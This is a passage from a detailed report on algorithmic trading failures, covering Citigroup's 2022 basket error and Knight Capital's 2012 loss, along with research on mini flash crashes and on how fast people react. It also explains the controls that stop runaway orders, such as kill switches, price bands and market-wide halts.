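It was a public holiday in Britain, and trading was thin. That may have especially affected Citigroup's program, which sized its orders by the usual trading volume at that time of day, so on a quiet morning they would have made up a larger share of the market. The fund company's program in the 2010 Flash Crash had a different weakness, since it sold faster as actual trading volume rose.

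An investment manager quoted by Bloomberg blamed the fall more on the other algorithms and stop orders that the first sales set off than on the mistake itself. This is plausible, but the British regulators wrote only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales and did not measure how much each contributed.

Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, found no fault in its systems and no reason to cancel the trades, according to a statement quoted in investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). The trades therefore stood, unlike those at the most extreme prices in the 2010 crash.

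Citigroup admitted the same day that one of its traders had made an error, but early explanations were unreliable. Cruise, reporting for Reuters, cited a source who linked the error to a miscalculation involving a Nasdaq index of Swedish companies. The British regulators published detailed accounts two years later.

### Who noticed at Citigroup

The team that normally watched this kind of order was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. The covering desk received 284 alerts, one for each oversized order, but its staff did not pass them on. They noticed the market falling, phoned other desks at the firm and searched the news for a cause while the alerts were on their own system.

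A separate team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that orders had been suspended. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to find the mistake. At 9:07, while checking something else, the trader saw that the desk's risk system showed a position of minus $800 million instead of about plus $1.1 billion. Cancelling took several attempts, and the last one succeeded at 9:10:30. At its average pace, the program would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

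The table compares the two failures. Knight's position is the sum of the shares it bought and those it sold short.

| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Time the program was trading | about 45 minutes | about 14 minutes |
| Unwanted position | $6.65 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Growth of the position per minute | $148 million | $101 million |
| Loss | more than $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2 million | $3.5 million |
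| Loss as a share of the position | 6.9% | 3.4% |

The unwanted positions grew at fairly similar speeds, so their sizes differed mostly because the programs ran for different lengths of time. Citigroup's error was easier to stop because the trader who made it knew what the position should have been and which order to cancel. Nobody at Knight had placed a wrong order, so although staff could see that the position was wrong, they didn't know where it came from.

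Knight also lost about twice as much as Citigroup for each dollar of its position, probably because Knight dominated trading in many of its stocks, while Citigroup's sales covered hundreds of companies in 13 countries.

### Earlier warnings

Both firms had already had smaller accidents that pointed to the same weaknesses. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery plans, and on Monday morning one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to post real quotes, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the immediate problem.

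Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring how often traders in Europe overrode soft blocks, including in the order system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to matter, and the firm took a minor loss. The trader explained that these pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. When most warnings are false alarms, traders get into the habit of dismissing them, and the trader in 2022 may have done so too.

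Citigroup had a software failure much like Knight's. In January 2021 its technicians switched off a redundant check, and a bug switched off several others with it, including the control against duplicate orders. In May the firm's systems began sending orders for a single share at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2:45, after generating 1,066,493 of them. At 600 a second, that many orders take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the bug had switched off the control that should have sent it.

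The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had identified between then and May 2022, but the London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket.

Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, about $78 million in total, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. BaFin, the German regulator, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt unit a further €13 million, a penalty Zawya links to the same event.

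### Two cases from 2026

In March 2026 the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $9 million for a failure on 24 January 2023. According to RTTNews' *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Mln Over 2023 Trading Disruption* (2026), the exchange had accidentally run its main and backup systems at the same time. The main system treated the opening auctions in more than 2,800 securities as complete and never held them. The exchange had no written procedure for checking that auctions had taken place, and it took nearly 90 minutes to learn the full extent of the problem. Knight had lacked a similar check to compare the orders leaving its router with those that had gone in.

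The other case involved a warning like Citigroup's pop-up. Also in March 2026, a cryptocurrency trader tried to exchange about $50 million of a dollar-linked token for AAVE, the token of a lending platform, in a market much too small for the order. U.Today's *'Fat Fiinger' Nightmare?* quotes the platform's chief executive as writing that its software had warned of an extraordinary price difference and that the trader had ticked a box on a phone to accept it. According to ITC.ua's *Криптотрейдер потерял 50 млн USDT, пытаясь купить токен AAVE*, the trader received 324 tokens worth about $36,000, while automated programs that profit from the order of transactions captured around $34 million. Both reports rely heavily on the companies involved, so the evidence is weaker than for Knight or Citigroup.

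## Can people notice a failure while it is happening?

People can stop a trading failure that lasts several minutes if they notice it, but the shortest crashes are over before anyone could press a button. Noticing that a price or a position is wrong also takes time, as it did at Citigroup in 2022, where it took 11 minutes. Explaining the failure afterwards has often taken years. As far as anyone knows, most of the programs in this section followed fixed rules, although price records rarely show what kind of program, or which person, sent an order.

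### How fast people react

In the simplest test of reaction time, a person presses a button as soon as a shape appears on a screen. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports results from 1,469 adults in New Zealand who took this test. The adults took 231 milliseconds on average to respond, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse.

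Choosing between two responses takes more than twice as long. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same researchers asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue letter P and another for any other letter or colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average and got about 6.5 per cent of the answers wrong. Even the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, took 472 milliseconds.

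Both tests are much easier than watching a market. The participants knew what to look for, expected it every second or two, and had a finger on the button. A trader who sees a share fall has to work out whether the cause is news, a large sale or a fault, and then decide what to do. In 550 milliseconds, a program as fast as the one Eurex measured in 2018 could react about 6.5 million times in a row.

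Slow reactions don't explain the losses at Knight Capital in 2012. If Knight's unwanted position had grown at that morning's average pace, someone who reacted to the first wrong trade in 550 milliseconds would have stopped it at about $1.4 million instead of $6.65 billion.

### Thousands of crashes that nobody saw

The fastest price moves came to light through a search of old data. After the crash of May 2010, the data company Nanex went through records of American share trading and found many sudden jumps in single shares, which it called mini flash crashes. To count as one, a price had to:

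- tick down at least ten times before ticking up
- fall by more than 0.8 per cent
- do so within 1.5 seconds

The same rules in reverse define an upward spike. The price of a $50 share must move more than 40 cents, and nearly all the trades would happen faster than a person could follow.

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted 18,520 of these events between 2006 and 2011, about a dozen per trading day. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, co-wrote the paper. The two events it illustrates each lasted 25 milliseconds. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

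The mini flash crashes were very unevenly spread over time. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) found that 2,919 of them occurred in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. That is more than 120 per trading day, yet the public didn't hear of them until late 2010.

Mini flash crashes were easy to miss because each affected only one stock, the price often recovered, and a chart with one point per minute might not show the crash. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, a study that looks for a link between these crashes and a larger event, reports that many market participants stopped tracking them because they were so frequent.

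### Does the market change below human reaction time?

Johnson and colleagues argue that on timescales shorter than about one second, the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase" with its own behaviour. They repeated the claim in a journal article, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

Johnson and colleagues' evidence is that the sizes of crashes and spikes are distributed differently once very short events are included. Price changes over longer periods roughly follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. For example, if 2 per cent moves are an eighth as common as 1 per cent moves, then 4 per cent moves are an eighth as common as 2 per cent moves. They found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law well. As they added shorter events,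 the power law stopped fitting at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

They compare the first number with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, which is about 650 milliseconds. They suggest that people respond faster to crashes than to spikes because most investors own shares and see a fall as a danger.

To explain why faster markets might jump more, they use a model in which N traders repeatedly choose among simple strategies. Each strategy reacts to the last m price changes, recorded only as "up" or "down". The number of distinct strategies is S = 2^(m+1). The typical size of a price swing, σ, depends on whether there are more traders or more strategies:

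- with fewer strategies than traders, σ is at least N × √((1 − 1/S²) ÷ 3S)
- with more strategies than traders, σ is about √(N × (1 − N/S))

If 1,000 traders look back over 12 price changes, they have 8,192 strategies to choose from and rarely pick the same one, and σ is about 30. If they look back over only three, they have 16 strategies, so more than 60 traders share each one on average. They then buy and sell in crowds, and σ is at least 144, almost five times as large.

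Johnson and colleagues argue that fast programs have to be simple and use little past information, which puts them in the crowded case. The argument is plausible and worth taking seriously if many firms may be running similar programs, but it shows only that crowding could produce sudden jumps. The data don't identify the traders, so we can't tell whether those in any real event were using the same strategy.

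The link to human reaction time is weaker. People can press a button in 231 milliseconds and make a simple choice in 550, so 650 milliseconds doesn't mark a particular limit on human reactions, and a different comparison would have given a different threshold. The explanation for the gap between crashes and spikes also came after the result. There may also be a statistical problem, because long events are much rarer than short ones, and a small sample can appear to fit a power law when it has too little data to reveal the mismatch. However, Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same change.

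The duration of a price move doesn't show how quickly anyone decided to trade. If a person spends ten minutes deciding to sell 50,000 shares and then sends one market order into a thin order book, the exchange may execute it within a few milliseconds. The price drop would then look like an ultrafast crash in the trading record, even though no program reacted to anything.

### How one order can cause a crash

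Golub and colleagues looked for this kind of cause in 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, the four months with the most events. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and involved 19 trades. They blame the events on an American trading rule and the division of trading among many exchanges.

The rule forbids an exchange from executing an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. It protects only the best price on each exchange. A trader who wants to act quickly can use an intermarket sweep order, which tells the exchange to trade immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The trader must send orders to the other exchanges at the same time to take the best offers there.

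Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each price from $10.00 down to $9.90, a cent apart. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader with 1,200 shares to sell sends 100 to B, to fill the orders at its best price, and the other 1,100 to A, where they fill every order down to $9.90. The price on A ticks down ten times and falls by 1 per cent within milliseconds, which meets Nanex's definition of a crash. Buyers on B still want 5,000 shares at $9.99.

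The trader would have received $45 more by sending 1,000 of those shares to B at $9.99. One reason to accept the loss is that the buyers on B might have left before a second order reached them. In 38 per cent of the events, Golub and colleagues found signs that traders had cancelled the best displayed quotes before the consolidated feed could report the change.

They traced 68 per cent of the events to sweep orders. In another 5 per cent, an exchange sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere to satisfy the rule, then executed the rest against its own order book. They couldn't classify the remaining 28 per cent. In one of their examples, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6 per cent, in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades involved, 57 came from sweep orders.

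Golub and colleagues still suspect that high-frequency traders sent most of these orders, because the orders were fast and ordinary investors can't send sweep orders themselves. This is only a guess, since brokers can send them too, and a broker may be using a program to trade for a pension fund that doesn't need to trade quickly.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, came to a similar conclusion by a different method. They found 5,529 events in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008, and measured the biggest single jump in the best price during each. In 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes, one order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. In more than 40 per cent of all events, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent threshold. If many small orders had pushed the price along, there should have been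 many small jumps instead.

This also helps explain why some shares had many more events than others. Goldman Sachs had 124 in 2008, while Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues compared the two companies' typical order books and found many empty price levels in Goldman's, so an order of the same size would move Goldman's price further. Johnson and colleagues had noticed that the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial companies, and compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a structure fails. A simpler explanation is that traders were afraid to hold bank shares in 2008, so order books were thinner and orders were larger and more urgent.

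The evidence from Braun and colleagues is seriously limited because their data record the time only to the nearest second, so several orders sent within a few milliseconds could look like one. In the preprint, they wrote that most events were "not primarily due" to high-frequency trading. In the published version, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), they claimed only that the events don't necessarily come from feedback between fast programs.

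Some of the events may also come from flaws in the data. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) shows half a second of trading in the oil company Suncor during which reports of trades reached the rest of the market late and in three bunches. A late bunch can look like a burst of trading if a data set records when reports arrived instead of when trades took place. Golub and colleagues used data recorded in this way, to the nearest 25 milliseconds. They also found some price changes of more than 100 per cent and left them out of their averages. It is unknown how many of the 18,520 events are errors.

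Together, the two studies are good evidence that single large orders caused a large share of mini flash crashes. They don't rule out crowding among programs as a cause of the rest.

The effects lasted longer than the events. Golub and colleagues found that the spread between the best buying and selling prices across the whole market averaged 0.24 per cent in the minute before an event and 0.58 per cent in the minute after it. Braun and colleagues found that the price had fully recovered after 100 trades in fewer than 40 per cent of the events they followed, although in about a quarter it had almost recovered after one trade. Someone watching the right share could therefore have noticed an event afterwards, even if nobody could have stepped in during it.

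### Do fast traders make extreme moves worse?

If people can't react in time, it matters what the fast programs do. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied this with data that separate HFT from other trading. They examined the largest 0.1 per cent of unexpected price moves over ten-second intervals. An American trading day has 2,340 such intervals, so an average share would have about two of these moves a day, and most were therefore much milder than a crash.

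There was little sign that HFT firms caused these moves. On average, they traded against them, buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. They did so even in the largest moves and in those that proved permanent, when the slower traders on the other side sometimes knew more than they did. Sokolov's thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), which contains the accepted version of the article, gives a likely reason for trading against the moves. The firms seem to have earned more on days with extreme moves, though the estimates are noisy.

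When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, however, HFT firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Brogaard and colleagues say the probable cause is the firms' own risk limits. Suppose a firm may hold no more than $10 million of shares in total and is willing to buy $1 million of any share that suddenly falls. It can easily do this when one share falls, but if 20 fall together, it reaches its limit after buying ten of them and must then stop buying or start selling.

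This makes the average result less reassuring. HFT firms helped most when a single share was in trouble and other investors could ignore it, and least when buyers were scarce across the whole market, as they were in May 2010. So the firms' calm behaviour in thousands of small price moves is poor evidence of how they will behave in a large one.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) questioned whether HFT firms help even in single shares. They studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010, using Nanex's method and a version of Brogaard and colleagues' method. They found that in extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, HFT firms made the fall significantly worse and slower traders helped prices recover. They described the HFT firms' overall behaviour as ambiguous.

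Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the time window. If fast traders sell 300 shares in the first second of a fall and buy 500 over the next nine, they make the fall worse at first but are net buyers over the full ten seconds. Brogaard and colleagues also looked at the moves second by second, so the window may not fully explain the disagreement. The 2019 study is a working paper, and both studies use data from around the financial crisis.

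More recent data suggest that falls in many shares at once differ from falls in a few. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, looked for sudden jumps in 300 Nasdaq shares between January 2017 and September 2020. Jumps involving fewer than about five companies mostly affected shares that were hard to trade. Larger ones often included Apple and Microsoft, which rarely jumped alone. Turiel and Aste suggest that fast traders and market makers with positions in many shares may have withdrawn from all of them at once. But they had no data on who was trading, and they measured prices once a minute, so news that affected many companies could have produced some of the same pattern.

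### Why explanations take so long

On 15 October 2014, the price of American government bonds moved sharply and then reversed without an obvious reason. The official report, published in 2015, used records of what individual firms traded in the bonds and in futures on them. But according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, the report concluded that these records "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement".

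The report found some of the conditions behind the move. Sokolov cites it as evidence that traders had reduced the quantities they were offering to buy and sell. It also pointed out how closely human and automated traders depended on each other. But it did not explain why the move happened on that day or why it was so large.

Better records may not solve the problem. Johnson and colleagues wrote that choosing between explanations of mini flash crashes might require data on who made each trade. The bond market investigators had such data and still found no single cause. There may not have been one. If ten firms each sell a little because the price has fallen, and their selling pushes it down further, each firm's trades make sense, and removing any one firm might change very little.

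A record of trades also shows what a program did but not why. Nobody could have worked out from market data alone that one of Knight's servers had missed an update.

Even the order of events can be hard to establish, because the events are timed by clocks in different places. Suppose the price of a future falls in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index falls in New Jersey four milliseconds later. If the clock in Chicago is five milliseconds ahead, the records will show the fund falling first, by one millisecond. An investigator would conclude that the trouble started in New Jersey. To get the order right, the clocks must agree to within much less than the delay between the two events.

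The study of races in London avoided this problem because one clock timed every message. Most researchers have had much coarser data. Braun and colleagues had to use data in one-second steps, and the fastest program of 2018 could have reacted nearly 12 million times within each step. Johnson complains that microsecond data are too expensive for most academics, so with a few exceptions they have studied prices over minutes or longer.

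Johnson's Suncor example shows why one accurate time for each trade may not be enough. A few milliseconds after each late bunch of reports arrived, the price began to behave differently. Johnson thinks that programs relying on the slower feed reacted as if trading had suddenly risen. Half a second of trading in one share can't prove this. But if he is right, investigators also need to know when each firm saw a trade, which may differ between firms and from when the trade happened.

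### How long each step took

The table compares five events. "Official explanation" means the first full account by a regulator.

| Event | Length | First automatic response | First human response | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs shares, 7 October 2008 | Less than 0.4 seconds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| E-mini future, 6 May 2010 | Fell for less than 5 minutes, then took about 25 to recover | Five-second trading pause, about 13 minutes after the large sale began | Unknown | Almost 5 months later |
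| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | About 45 minutes | Warning emails, from 89 minutes before the faulty trading began | After the market opened, exact time unknown | 2013 |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | About 14 minutes | Warnings and blocks, before selling began | About 11 minutes after selling began | About 2 years later |
| New York Stock Exchange opening auctions, 24 January 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but staff took nearly 90 minutes to learn the full extent | March 2026, just over 3 years later |

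At both Knight and Citigroup, the first automatic warning came before the first unwanted trade. Knight's staff had about twice as long to read its warning emails as the failure lasted.

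## What stops a runaway program or market?

Automatic checks can block a bad order before it leaves the firm. If they miss it, price limits and trading halts can keep it from moving prices much further. These controls follow fixed rules and work the same way whether a person, a hand-written program or a learning agent sent the order. They measure prices, sizes and message rates, so most of them miss an order that is wrong but looks ordinary.

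The table lists the brakes in the order in which a faulty order would meet them.

| Brake | What sets it off | How fast it acts | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | An order outside the firm's limits | Before the order leaves the firm | No, unless a trader can override the warning |
| Kill switch | A decision that something is wrong | Immediately after the decision | Usually |
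| Exchange's own checks | An order or message rate outside the exchange's limits | Usually before the order enters the book | No |
| Price band | A share price that moves too far from its recent average | At once, with a pause after 15 seconds | No |
| Market-wide halt | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 | Within seconds | No for shares, but yes for futures in March 2020 |
| Cancellation of trades | A ruling that trades were invalid | Often hours | Usually |

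### Checks inside the firm

The Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, requires any American broker that trades directly on an exchange to have pre-trade controls "reasonably designed" to limit its financial exposure (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The rule also covers customers who use the broker's connection, so an HFT firm that isn't a broker can't avoid the checks. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that brokers should test the controls periodically and that the chief executive must certify them every year.

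Under the SEC's rule, each firm chooses its own limits. Knight Capital failed 21 months after the SEC adopted the rule. The firm had set a $2 million limit but had never connected it to the faulty router.

The EU's requirements under MiFID II are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires checks before an order leaves the firm, live alerts during trading, and further checks afterwards. The pre-trade checks listed by the FIX Trading Community, an industry standards body, include price collars, which block or cancel orders at prices outside a set range, and maximum order values, which stop unusually large orders. A maximum order value applies to each order separately, so most of the orders in Citigroup's 2022 basket got through.

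RTS 6 also requires firms to have a set method for testing a program before they first use it or substantially change it. Firms' other duties include stress tests under extreme but plausible market conditions and a yearly review of their own compliance, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money, its first on this subject since 2018. The review created no new obligations, according to GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*. According to *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, most of the firms understood the rules, but their compliance varied significantly even after allowing for their size and complexity. The sample is small, but these firms specialize in automated trading and had had more than seven years to comply.

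### The kill switch

When a bad order gets through, the firm can still cancel whatever has not yet traded. RTS 6 requires every firm that uses algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on any or all venues. According to ESMA, firms can use a button or a set of procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to cancel all the orders or any part of them.

Being able to cancel only some orders is useful. Suppose a firm makes markets in 500 stocks and one of its programs goes wrong in a single stock. Cancelling every order would stop the faulty trading, but it would also remove the firm's quotes for the other 499 stocks. If many firms did that at once, investors would struggle to sell, as they did in May 2010.

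A kill switch also can't reverse trades. If Knight's staff had used one after ten minutes, the firm would already have built up about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming that morning's average pace. Cancelling open orders alone would not have been enough, because the router would have kept sending new ones.

### Checks at the exchange

The EU's rules for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017, known as RTS 7), require exchanges to have their own controls before and after each trade and to set out the controls their members need. The exchanges' controls give some protection when a firm's own checks fail.

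An exchange knows less about an order than the firm that sent it. It can reject an order that is too large or absurdly priced, but it couldn't have known that Knight's customers had asked for far fewer shares than Knight was buying. It can more easily notice an unusual number of messages, as one exchange did in May 2021 before Citigroup noticed.

### Price bands for single shares

After the 2010 crash, American regulators banned stub quotes and introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. The current version, called limit up-limit down, prevents a stock from trading too far above or below a reference price, which the NYSE describes as the average price of trades over the previous five minutes.

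Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs* gives the width of the bands on either side of the reference price:

| Previous closing price | Large companies and busy funds (Tier 1) | Most other shares and funds (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Less than $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands used to be twice as wide near the start and end of the day, but the exchanges ended this for some securities in February 2020.

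The LULD Plan, the scheme's official website, uses the example of a $25 stock with a band from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose a faulty program starts selling this stock at 11 a.m.:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The program starts selling at $25.00. |
| 11:00:02 | It has used up every order to buy at $23.75 or more. Its next 5,000 shares are on offer at $23.75, and a 15-second countdown begins. |
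| 11:00:17 | Some of those shares are still unsold, so the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on all venues. |
| 11:05:17 | The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction or extends the pause by up to five minutes. |
| 11:10:17 | The extension ends. |

Other traders may offer to buy at $23.50 during the countdown, but nobody can sell to them at that price. If someone buys all 5,000 shares at $23.75 before 11:00:17, trading continues without a pause. The countdown gives buyers a chance to return after a fall caused only by a thin order book.

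The price limit itself applies immediately, so it works against even the fastest programs. In the thin order book described at the start, the investor's last 800 shares sold for $9.00. With a 5 per cent band around $10.00, those shares would have remained on offer at $9.50. The band would not have stopped most mini flash crashes, though, because a fall of 0.8 per cent is well inside it.

A price band also can't stop a slow fall, because the reference price is a five-minute average that follows the share price down. If a share loses 0.5 per cent a minute, its price stays only a little over 1 per cent below that average, so it could fall by 26 per cent in an hour without touching a 5 per cent band. A steady fall would have to be about 2 per cent a minute to trigger a pause.

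European exchanges must also have ways to manage sudden price moves, but the EU sets no common percentage limits. In April 2025 ESMA sent the European Commission draft rules on circuit breakers, called RTS 7a, along with its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS)* (2025). The draft would require exchanges to consider an instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility when setting their limits, and to base changes on statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). The existing rules, RTS 7, apply until the new ones take effect.

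### The pauses of 24 August 2015

The American price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the bands caused 1,278 trading pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. The affected products averaged just over three pauses each, or at least 16 minutes without trading. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

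Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Dealers normally prevent this through arbitrage, buying the cheap fund and selling its holdings. But many of the holdings were not yet trading on their main exchange that morning, so they were harder to sell and value.

The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff study of that day, found that by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Late openings can't fully explain the funds' extreme price swings, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 had them too, although all its Nasdaq shares opened on time. Traders were also offering to buy or sell over 90 per cent less of these funds than usual close to the best price, while trading volume was several times higher.

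The pauses may well have slowed the recovery, because a dealer can't correct the price of a fund that isn't trading. A paused share also makes every fund that holds it harder to value. The pauses did not start the falls, since a share's price has to move sharply before trading in it is paused.

The fund industry's association, ICI, blamed flaws in the trading rules, not the design of the funds. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the heads of two exchange groups, who had less reason to criticise the rules, agreed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that differences in how exchanges responded had made the problems worse and the exchanges were aligning their procedures.

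A market-wide halt would have stopped trading in all shares and funds together for 15 minutes, but the S&P 500 never fell by the 7 per cent needed to trigger one. The published index fell by only 5.2 per cent, although the largest fund tracking it fell by 7.8 per cent and that fund's holdings fell by 8 per cent. The index still used Friday's closing price for any company whose shares had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. An index calculated this way shows a fall of only 5 per cent if half of it by value has fallen 10 per cent and the other half has not started trading.

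### Market-wide halts

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent in one day the previous October. In May 2010 the lowest threshold for a halt was a 10 per cent fall, so the Dow's fall of about 9 per cent did not stop share trading. However, a separate safeguard paused trading in the E-mini future for five seconds.

The present thresholds date from 2012. The SEC made them permanent at the New York Stock Exchange in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). All three measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close:

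- 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes
- 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes
- 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. Because these halts depend on the fall from the previous close, a slow decline can trigger them even if no individual share reaches its price band.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the index reached the first threshold on four days, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers.

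| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. A computer compared the index with the thresholds once a second and sent the halt message automatically. In Chicago, staff at CME had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

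The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the index fell to new lows after the halts on all four days, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen without them. The group included the exchanges that run the halts and several large trading firms.

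That October, CME raised the overnight limit on falls in its share index futures from 5 per cent to 7 per cent. It also changed its rules so that the futures reopen five minutes before shares do after a market-wide halt, which gives traders an early indication of prices.

Crypto exchanges have no common trading halt. If one exchange halts trading in a token, the others can keep trading it, and people who want to sell can move to them.

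### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The main objection to market-wide halts is that they may speed up the fall they are meant to slow. If the index is down 6 per cent, an investor who planned to sell that afternoon may sell immediately for fear that trading will halt at 7 per cent before they can. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

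In 2016 a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee pointed to China, where selling had intensified as the market neared a 7 per cent limit and traders hurried to finish before it closed. The subcommittee recommended raising the first American threshold to about 10 per cent.

The American halts raised a similar worry when they were first used, on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.5 per cent and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. The thresholds were close together, and many in the industry believed that fear of reaching the second had added to the selling.

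The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. The index fell 6.1 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent threshold, and 12.2 per cent on 16 March without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. According to Global Trading, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges also found evidence inconsistent with a magnet effect, though the federation represents exchanges and so isn't neutral.

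This evidence is limited because investors had time to see a halt coming in only one of the four cases, on 18 March, when the market slid towards the 7 per cent threshold during the day. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, which left almost no time for a rush. The halts on 9 and 12 March came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen to their limit overnight.

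The length of the halt may also explain the difference. In China and in 1997, sellers feared being unable to trade for the rest of the day, while a 7 per cent fall in the US market now stops trading for only 15 minutes. A magnet effect is therefore most likely near the 20 per cent threshold, which stops trading for the rest of the day but has never been triggered. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect there because it lacked data.

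### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel some trades after they happen. American options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that were reported after the halts of March 2020 began. These decisions were fairly easy because the cut-off was a known time.

Cancelling trades because the price was wrong is harder. RTS 7 requires European exchanges to be able to cancel trades when their own trading systems or volatility controls malfunction. This requirement doesn't cover a trader's typing error, which is why Citigroup's trades in Stockholm were not cancelled in 2022.

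On the evening of the flash crash in May 2010, American exchanges chose to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Suppose a share had cost $40 at 2:40, and a trader bought 1,000 at $15 and sold them half an hour later at $38, expecting a profit of $23,000. The exchange would cancel the purchase, which was 62.5 per cent below the 2:40 price, but let the sale stand. The trader would then have sold 1,000 shares without owning any, and buying them back at $40 would turn the profit into a loss of $2,000.

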